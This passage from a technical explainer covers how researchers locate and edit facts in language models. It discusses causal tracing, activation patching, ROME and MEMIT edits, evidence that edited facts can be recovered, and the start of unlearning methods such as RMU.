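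The method starts from a known component, so it can't find a backup for a fact until someone has located part of the main route. A growing effect also doesn't prove that a component stores a copy. The component might be a counterweight that contains nothing about the fact and was only responding to the part that stored it. Someone trying to erase a home address would need to remove a second copy but not a counterweight.

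Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for backup circuits in four models after the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things was removed. The search recovered almost none of the behaviour, although it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

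## Tracing experiments: which layers recall a fact

An ablation breaks one part of a working run, while tracing starts with a run that no longer gives the right answer and repairs one part to see whether the answer comes back. Meng and colleagues based the best-known claim that facts are located at particular depths in a network on an experiment of this kind.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. For example, the prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle" and the subject (the thing the fact is about) is the Space Needle.

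1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, at one token and one layer, with its clean value. The model computes everything after that as usual.

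The effect of the activation is the probability it brings back:

effect = P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the noised run)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noised run, so fully undoing the effect of the noise would add about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, added 8.7 points. Late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

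The stream at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers have added, so the peak there doesn't show that layer 15 itself recalls the fact. The researchers therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, for a window covering layers 13 to 22. The attention effect at the same token reached only 1.6 points.

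Another test gives stronger evidence that the MLPs are involved. The researchers restored the stream at the subject but fixed the outputs of the later MLPs there at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. A clean early vector therefore helps only if the middle MLPs can process it, and by the higher layers the stream already contains their outputs.

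### Noise, window and metric

The peak depends heavily on how the experimenter damages the run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. For example, they changed "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The MLP effect in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

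Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training, so they disrupt its mechanisms as well as removing information. They found some evidence for this in the indirect-object task. The name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, normally give that name 58% of their attention. With noise on the repeated name, they divided their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention fully repaired the answer after a replacement, but only about half as much after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

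The results also depend on the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings. With a third of that amount, the answers changed so little that there was hardly anything to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with even slightly less noise than in the original setting, the model can still answer correctly.

Restoring a window of layers together makes the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLP outputs together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers might together produce something that none produces alone, or restoring a whole stretch of layers might keep noised contributions out of the residual stream. Either way, the result applies to the group of layers,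 and a window of ten covers a fifth of the model.

Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the metric. When the researchers replaced the subject, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by the difference between two logits. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by the logit measure. The metrics can disagree because equal gains in logits can produce unequal gains in probability. If only two answers are possible, raising the right one's lead from 0 to 2 logits adds 38 percentage points of probability, but raising it from −4 to −2 adds only 10.

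Experimenters sometimes patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole vector, which can create an effect that the model's normal computation doesn't have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 for Merkel and −2 for Gates, but it has no effect on later components. The second does affect them, but it is 0 for both people. Replacing the whole Gates vector (−2, 0) with the Merkel vector (2, 0) changes nothing downstream. But patching only along the direction (1, 1) turns (−2, 0) into (0, 2), and the nonzero second coordinate can change the answer. Causal tracing avoids this error because it restores whole vectors.

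### What tracing leaves out

Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to repair a particular damaged run. The test can't find components that work the same way in the clean and damaged runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to the difference between the two people, but not components that detect that the answer should be a country.

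Tracing also can't find an unused copy of a fact, such as the one at layer 14 of the invented circuit. The layer 14 MLP outputs zero in the clean run, so pasting that output into the noised run can't restore the answer.

### Individual facts

Results varied widely across the 1,000 facts. For a typical prompt, Meng and colleagues could find some window of MLP outputs that nearly restored the answer's probability, to 23.6% on average. The best single position for all prompts restored it only to 15.0%. Part of the gap exists because picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the result, but the best position also differed between facts. The last token of the subject wasn't always decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the model seemed to retrieve the manufacturer at "Windows". For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the important word was "Mitsubishi".

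In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) plotted where tracing located each of 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J. In their Space Needle example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Well-known editing methods change layers 4 to 9 of this model, in line with the average tracing result. But for many facts, tracing found the largest effect at other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

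These positions are uncertain. Hase and colleagues found that the peaks moved towards the first and last layers when they used smaller windows. They attribute this mainly to the window being cut off at the ends of the model. With a window of ten, the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, so layer 5 has an advantage. When they compared tracing with editing, they also used each layer's largest effect at any token, so a late peak may not be at the subject.

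Few facts seemed to depend on a small number of layers. Hase and colleagues called a fact concentrated if no more than three other layers had at least half the peak effect, and only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. The true number is probably higher. With their window of five layers, a fact that depended on layer 10 alone would show the peak effect at layers 8 to 12, because all five windows include layer 10. It would not qualify, because four other layers would match the peak.

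### Three stages of recall

Tracing shows where an activation is sufficient, but not how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the whole route in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each. They describe three stages:

1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the stream at its last token.
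2. Information about the relation, meaning what the prompt asks about the subject, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers picks out the requested fact and copies it to the last token.

To check the first stage, they decoded the stream at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of related tokens rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4% when they decoded the average of the name's embeddings. Early layers are hard to decode this way, which could explain some of the rise. But setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while setting attention outputs to zero in the same way cut it by less than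 30%.

For the other stages, they blocked the last token's attention to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information could otherwise travel through a neighbouring layer.

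In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention sublayer at the last token. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%. When an attention sublayer did this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

Some of the knowledge may be in the attention heads. A head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. This analysis is approximate because it used token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that heads receive. In GPT-2, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, well above the MLP peak that causal tracing found. Editing only the middle MLPs would leave these links in place.

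### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at the last token of the prompt and found that the answer often wins because several different contributions add up. Take "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads, called subject heads, attend to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject. With invented numbers:

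| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group is enough to determine the answer alone, but "Italy" has the highest total when their contributions are added. This differs from the redundancy in the invented circuit, where layers 8 and 14 can each supply "German" without the other.

The researchers also found mixed heads, which attend to both parts of the prompt, and MLPs that promote many possible answers. They measured each group's direct effect on the correct logit over 106 prompts in Pythia-2.8b, leaving out several components that lowered that logit. Subject heads accounted for 18% of the total, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%.

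To check that each group mattered, they removed its direct contribution to the logits but left the inputs of later components unchanged, so that self-repair couldn't offset the removal. The groups' relative importance depended on the question. For questions about countries, the loss rose by 250% without the subject heads and by 710% without the relation heads. For questions about which sport someone plays, it rose by only 17% without the subject heads but by 346% without the mixed heads.

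The additive and three-stage accounts differ on how selective attention is. In the three-stage account, the last token uses the relation to retrieve a particular fact. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that changed their attention to the subject in an interpretable way when the question changed, all of them for facts about countries. Other subject heads extracted the same kind of fact whatever the question. One still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads and MLPs then help the relevant answer score highest.

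About half of the measured total came from relation heads and MLPs whose contributions mostly didn't depend on the subject. Causal tracing would largely miss them, because adding noise to "Colosseum" barely changes their contributions. They also contain little or nothing about the Colosseum, so removing them would damage the answers to every question about countries without erasing this fact.

The evidence comes mainly from one model and a small set of hand-written prompts, and the boundaries between types of head are partly arbitrary. The researchers called a head a subject head if its direct effect through the subject's tokens was more than ten times its effect through the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. The distinction weakens in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where one head attended only to the relation but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer"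 for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the name, the head no longer favored the right sport, so information about the person had evidently reached those tokens before the head read them.

### Minimal paths

Hochman and colleagues designed two operations to find out how many layers must process the subject before the model can recall a fact about it. The experiments above do not establish this number.

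The first, called lock, freezes the name's vector after some layer and feeds that same vector to every later layer. It finds the earliest layer after which the vector can be frozen and the model can still answer.

The second, called isolate, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", it works as follows:

1. Feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into the first chosen layer.
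2. Feed each chosen layer's output at the name directly into the next chosen layer.
3. At all the layers in between, replace the vector at the name with the one from the same prompt about Bill Gates.

Later tokens that attend to the name at the unchosen layers therefore receive information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need information about Merkel at those layers.

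A greedy search then builds the path, at each step making the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the paper's illustration, locking first works at layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces "English", so the search falls back to layer 4, which preserves the answer, "German". From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search continues until the model can answer with the name's vector locked.

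After finding this primary path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified. The second search often produced a deeper alternative path. The table gives averages except where it shows percentages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary path: steps, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Primary path: last layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
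| Primary path: skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: steps, including the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Alternative path: last layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Alternative path: skip size, in layers | 6.5 | 10.4 |

Recall needed several layers in both models. The evidence that it skips layers is much stronger in Qwen, since about two-thirds of Llama's primary paths skip none.

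Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across many layers. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because a layer can be necessary for recalling a fact without storing any of it, as with layer 4 of the invented circuit. They note that a layer on the path might extract the fact, prepare the vector for extraction or convert the result into a usable form.

The paths also show that later tokens use more than the name's final vector. In 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass clean information from the name to later tokens. In about 15% of all paths, this was necessary at the first layer, where the researchers didn't expect the model to have retrieved the fact yet. Perhaps later tokens sometimes receive the subject's identity early and help retrieve the fact.

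### Deeper alternatives

Unlike causal tracing, this method can reveal a copy that is inactive in a normal run. Isolate makes the deeper layers process Merkel's vector after the earlier layers have received Gates's, so a backup like the layer 14 MLP can act. Two paths may still depend on a single stored copy, because the search requires only that the paths differ. They could share the layer that contains the fact, although the alternatives mostly used deeper layers than the primary paths.

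Parts of different paths can sometimes work together. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one and found at least one working combination for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Their greedy search misses many possible paths, so there are probably more.

The depth of the alternative paths is less certain than their existence. In a further test, the researchers gave the skipped layers the most recent output from the path instead of activations about another person. The primary paths barely changed, but the alternative paths now ended at layer 17.7 on average in Llama, up from 13.9, and at 20.9 in Qwen, up from 18.1. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about Gates had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

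They also caution that the alternative paths may play no part in ordinary recall and could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". Anyone erasing a fact would need to know whether such a path still works after the edit. These experiments don't test that, because they change activations, not weights.

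## Editing experiments: whether to edit where a fact is traced

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore designed a method to rewrite a fact by changing one of those MLPs, and took its success as confirmation that the facts were located there. Later experiments that compared tracing and editing results fact by fact showed little connection between them.

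### How ROME changes one layer

The method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only an MLP's second weight matrix, W, which turns the activations inside the MLP into its output. Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of activations at a token as a key, k, and the MLP's whole output as the value, v = Wk, rather than treating each neuron as a separate memory.

Suppose the layer already maps many keys to values. Let the columns of K be the keys and the columns of V the values. The derivation assumes that W is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimizes ‖WK − V‖². This implies

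WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

To make "French" Angela Merkel's mother tongue, the editor needs a new matrix Ŵ that turns Merkel's key k\* into a chosen value v\* and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² such that Ŵk\* = v\*

A vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, the new matrix is

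Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The update is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank one" means. It also affects other keys. A key k receives this fraction of the full change v\* − Wk\*:

((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps this side effect small for common keys. Suppose keys have two entries, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). The key (1, 0), in the heavily used direction, receives 20% of the change, while (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, each would receive 50%.

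The editor still has to choose k\* and v\*. Meng and colleagues computed k\* by putting short random texts in front of the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. They found v\* by keeping the weights fixed and using gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output at that token until the model predicted the new answer. They added a penalty for changing how the model continues a prompt such as "Angela Merkel is a".

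The search for v\* runs through every later layer, so it finds a vector that makes the rest of the model answer "French", which may not be the vector this layer would normally use for "French". In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a ROME edit at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the model name Berlin as the capital of Madagascar, but "Berlin" was the top-ranked next token only from layer 23 onward.

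In 7,500 tests of ROME on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and its edits generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified.

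ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the subject after the last of these layers. If there are five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the difference between the current vector and this target, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. This works because the layers' contributions add up in the stream. According to Hase and colleagues, the two methods differ only in this spreading when they edit a single fact.

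### Tracing as a guide to the edit layer

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer for editing it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success with a rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new answer:

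rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875. For each fact and layer, they also measured the tracing effect as a share of the drop that noise had caused in the true answer's probability.

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak one. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, a weak correlation in the opposite direction. At most other layers it was close to zero.

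Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so knowing where tracing located a fact added 0.1 percentage points to what the edit layer already explained.

The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. This subset matters because a fact spread over the whole model would be partly present at any layer an editor chose.

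### Scores near the ceiling

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain.

The ceiling also affects the 0.947. If eight of the nine layers always scored 1 and the last, layer 28, always scored 0, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.31. The regression on tracing alone explained almost nothing, so its typical error of 0.315 is close to the standard deviation of the real scores, which probably came close to this pattern. Most of the edit layer's predictive power would then come from the difference between layer 28 and the rest.

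ROME fails at layer 28, GPT-J's last layer, because it changes the MLP's output at the subject, and no later attention layer can carry that change to the end of the prompt. The failure is therefore unrelated to where GPT-J stores facts.

Other measures leave more room for variation. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score measures how little the edit changes predictions for similar subjects. For ROME, the R² values were:

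| Measure | Edit layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Average of the three | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

For paraphrases, the edit layer left 72% of the variance unexplained, and adding tracing as a predictor explained only about 3% of that. The ceiling exaggerates the contrast between the two predictors, but it doesn't seem to obscure a strong link between tracing and editing.

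The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects matter. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability of those descriptions. By this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, roughly the reverse of the pattern for the other scores.

### Five versions of the editing problem

Inserting a false fact might be the wrong test, because tracing measures what restores a true answer and so might be more useful for strengthening or removing one. Hase and colleagues compared five editing problems, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They applied four methods to each problem: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five. The last column gives the largest increase in R², across the four methods, when tracing is added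 to the edit layer as a predictor of the rewrite score.

| Problem | Goal of the edit | Largest increase in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more probable | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer, "Spain", less probable | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" even more probable | 0.011 |
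| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing uses the same noised input and target as causal tracing. It showed the strongest link between tracing results and editing success, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noise, since changing the target or direction of the edit made little difference. They also concede that Fact Forcing has little practical use.

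Fact Erasure is closer to what someone removing private data would want, and tracing added almost nothing there. But the test measures only whether the true answer becomes less probable, which can happen while the information remains in the weights.

### Why edits work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that earlier or later layers have added. In the logit example above, layer 18 did this by adding enough "French" to outweigh "German". On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happened to use some of them.

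They see a difficulty with this explanation because rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. ROME may avoid this problem because it fits v\* to the layers after the edit, whereas a moved layer keeps producing outputs suited to its old position.

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit changes a stage the computation has to pass through. This explanation fits edits in early layers, but it fits less well with ROME's high scores at layer 25 of GPT-J if GPT-J finishes processing the name as early as the two models they studied did. An override explains those scores more easily, provided that some later attention still reads the subject.

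Tracing and editing can still agree on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two ordinary language models and two diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. In all four, tracing and direct editing tests pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings, because a region can be a good place to edit on average even when tracing doesn't show which layer is best for a particular fact.

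It is still unclear whether early MLPs are the best place to edit in general. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies in which editing MLPs or attention in deeper layers worked better.

### One layer for most facts

If each fact needed its own edit layer, using a single layer for all of them would make edits much less accurate. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this with R-ROME, a refined version of ROME. They edited every fact at every layer and recorded the best result for each fact. They also found the single layer with the best average, which they call a golden layer. In the table, the first percentage in each cell is the rewrite accuracy with the best layer for each fact, and the second is the accuracy with one fixed layer.

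| Model | zsRE | WikiBio | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 89.0 / 82.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 100.0 / 99.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.97 / 97.6 | 93.0 / 85.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The difference was statistically significant in 9 of 15 comparisons across five datasets and three models, but it was usually small. The main exceptions were on WikiBio, where the prompts are long. The comparison also favours the layer chosen for each fact, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results and may have picked some layers that did well by chance.

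The layers where editing worked well overlapped across datasets but were at different depths in different models. In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen using a tenth of a dataset also worked well on the rest.

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find such a layer without trying them all. For each layer L, they compute

score(L) = Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

The sum runs over a set of sample edits, and ∇_L is the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. A layer scores highly if the weight changes that make the old answer more probable also make the new one more probable. On GPT-2 XL, choosing the layer by this score gave an overall editing score about 2% higher, on average, than choosing it by causal tracing. On WikiBio with Gemma3-12B, the gain in rewrite accuracy reached 19%. But tracing beat a random choice of layer, so it gives some information about which layers are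 good for editing in general.

Datta and colleagues interpret golden layers as a sign that knowledge relevant to editing is unevenly distributed across the model. These layers may instead work well because they come late enough for the model to have identified the subject, but early enough for later attention layers to use the change. If so, the same layer would suit most edits regardless of where the model stored each fact.

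### A successful edit as evidence of location

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this check can be misleading. Their example is truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers).

Wang and Veitch began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each head to tell truthful from untruthful answers, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a vector to each selected head's output while the model generates text. The vector is the difference between the head's average activations for truthful and untruthful answers, scaled to the head's normal variation. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. Editing the 16 selected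 heads produced much better scores than editing random sets of 16, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right place.

However, the same activations determined both which heads the method selected and which vectors it added. A head with a poor probe probably also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each set of heads by training the edit on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. With these stronger edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the heads selected by probing, and nearly as well as fine-tuning that could use every head.

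Sixteen heads might be enough to control almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits on single heads. They tried 24 at random. Five worked as well as fine-tuning the full set, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430.

A successful edit is good evidence of location only if the edit would probably have failed elsewhere. Suppose truthfulness were located in exactly one of the 1,024 heads, and an edit there were certain to succeed. If edits also succeed at 5 in 24 of the other heads, success at a randomly chosen head raises the probability that truthfulness is located there from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. ROME edits to GPT-J work almost equally well at every tested layer except the last, so their success is even less informative.

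The probed heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, so they may be special in some weaker sense. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, and many heads might influence it even if a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, had a narrower location. But a researcher who proposes a location for a fact should meet the same standard, by optimizing edits of the same size at many other places and checking whether the proposed one does better.

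### Old facts after an edit

For the key k\*, ROME makes the edited layer output v\* instead of Wk\*, which removes whatever Wk\* contributed to the old answer. But it leaves the weights of all other layers unchanged, and the search for v\* optimizes only for a high probability of the new answer. In the invented circuit, an edit at layer 8 would make that layer add "French". Layer 14 would add nothing because the stream would already contain a language, but its weights would still contain "German".

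Edited models often fail to apply the new fact to related questions. In Datta and colleagues' tests on zsRE, GPT-2 XL edited at a well-chosen layer scored 98.5% on the edited questions but only 47.6% on related ones, a measure called portability. The old fact may still influence those answers, or the model may not connect the new fact with the related questions.

Patil, Hase and Bansal looked for deleted facts more directly in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They recovered supposedly deleted answers up to 38% of the time by decoding the middle layers of edited models and rephrasing the questions. They counted an answer as recovered if it appeared anywhere in a limited list of candidates.

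Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, restored edited models' old answers by adding text before the prompt. In one example, ROME had edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as the US president. The edited model answered "Donald Trump" to the plain prompt, but went back to "Joe Biden" when "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" was added before it.

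Xie and colleagues used three kinds of added text: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. ROME succeeded on all the plain prompts in their test set, but the old answer returned in 38% of cases with the question, 62% with the repeated answer and 55% with the summary. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, the rates were 35%, 68% and 73%. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the test set was built from cases in which they had already seen an old answer return.

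The added text also contains the old answer, so the model might copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt without retrieving it from its weights. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to attention heads in later layers. When they zeroed the most important heads in the ROME-edited Llama model, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. They take this as evidence that the heads contain the old knowledge. They also found directions in the heads' output matrices that decoded to the old answer much more often than to the new one, but they had selected directions that supported the old answer. Heads that copied names from the added text could produce all of these results.

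Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this problem by recovering old answers without mentioning them in the prompt. They trained a single mask, a list of positions in the edited weight matrix to set to zero, for 3,000 different edits. Training favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, zeroed few weights, and kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model. They then tested the mask on edits to other facts, 1,700 made with ROME and 1,000 with MEMIT.

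| Method and model | Weights zeroed in the edited layer | Old answer beats new answer | Top prediction matches original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. Holmov and colleagues report a reversal rate of over 70% on new edits, which holds for four of the six combinations. The match with the original model's top prediction is stronger evidence than the reversal rate that facts survive, since a mask could make a false answer less probable than the old one by disrupting the edit. The mask can't have memorized the answers, because its training data didn't include the test edits,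 although both covered the same ten kinds of fact.

Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work by attracting too much attention. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the target answer 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then added much more support for the new answer, while the later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed most of this extra attention, but applying it during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

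They conclude that this mechanism is necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights. Zeroing a tenth of a layer's matrix may also have caused some of the failures, regardless of what those weights normally do. The reversals are more convincing evidence that ROME and MEMIT usually suppress a fact without erasing it. But the reversals don't establish whether the surviving information is in the remaining weights of the edited layer, in layers the edit never touched, or in both.

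## Unlearning experiments on ordinarily trained models

Developers of unlearning methods have to choose which layers to change, as people who edit single facts do, but they often want to remove a whole subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. In some tests, researchers know which weights store the knowledge. In an ordinarily trained model, nobody can check the choice of layers against the knowledge's true location. Researchers can only compare how much the model forgets, what else it loses, and how easily the forgotten answers return.

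### RMU

One of the most common methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU trains the model to produce a meaningless vector at one chosen layer whenever it reads text from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the two parts of its loss, which amount to

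loss = ‖h_new(forget token) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(retain token) − h_old(retain token)‖²

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, in either the new or the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes to h on other text. Training changes weights, usually MLP weights, only in the chosen layer and the two before it. For example, *REVS* (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J with the loss at layer 7 and updates to layers 5 to 7.

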